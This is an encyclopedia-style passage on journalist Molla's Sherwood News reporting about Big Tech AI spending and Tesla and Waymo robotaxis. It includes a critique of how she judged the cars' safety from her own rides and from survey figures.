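After Molla moved to Sherwood News in 2024, her work on AI was more about companies and investors than about the workplace. *Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, and Meta plan to spend more than $700 billion* (Molla, 2026), a typical short item, charts the four companies' combined planned capital spending for the year, much of it on AI infrastructure. The total was nearly double what they spent in 2025. Alphabet and Meta gave ranges, so the four plans add up to between $695 billion and $725 billion, and the headline is accurate for all but the very bottom of that range.

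She also wrote repeatedly about driverless taxis, which depend on AI, often checking Tesla's promises. In May 2025, a month before the planned launch in Austin, *Tesla is supposed to offer driverless robotaxis next month* cited a report by The Information that the company had not yet tested a ride without a person in the car. The next year, *Tesla's ride-hailing service is looking a lot more like Uber's than Waymo's* cited Reuters' reporting that Tesla had logged no autonomous test miles on California roads in 2025.

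Tesla's share price jumped in January 2026 when its chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that cars in Austin were starting to run without safety monitors, the employees who sit in front in case something goes wrong. Molla reported in *The vast majority of Tesla Robotaxi rides in Austin still have a safety driver* that observers had counted only two cars without monitors in a fleet of about 45, and that the number didn't seem to have grown much since. The report is useful to readers who trade shares, because the announcement was true but easy to mistake for a much larger change.

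Her opinions are clearest in Sherwood News' *Robotaxis actually rule?*, a first-person feature from 2026 with her own photographs. She had thought of driverless cars, and the AI that powers them, as "cringe", but after dozens of rides around San Francisco she felt "surprisingly safe" and preferred them to human drivers. She also reported failures, including a Tesla that circled a roundabout three times before she asked the safety monitor to take over.

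Dozens of rides are enough to judge comfort, waiting times and awkward drop-offs, but not safety, because serious crashes are rare even with bad drivers. Molla mentioned that there was much more safety data than before but gave no crash rates. Her survey figures have the same weakness as her interviews in April 2023. In cities where Waymo operates, 20% of consumers had tried one of its cars and 90% of those would do so again, but people who are frightened of driverless cars mostly don't ride in them. Nationally, 53% said they would never ride in a driverless car.

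She expected driverless cars to spread city by city and people to gradually stop noticing them, much as she had expected AI's effects on work to take years. She doesn't take a position on AI safety or on how governments should regulate AI in any of these articles.
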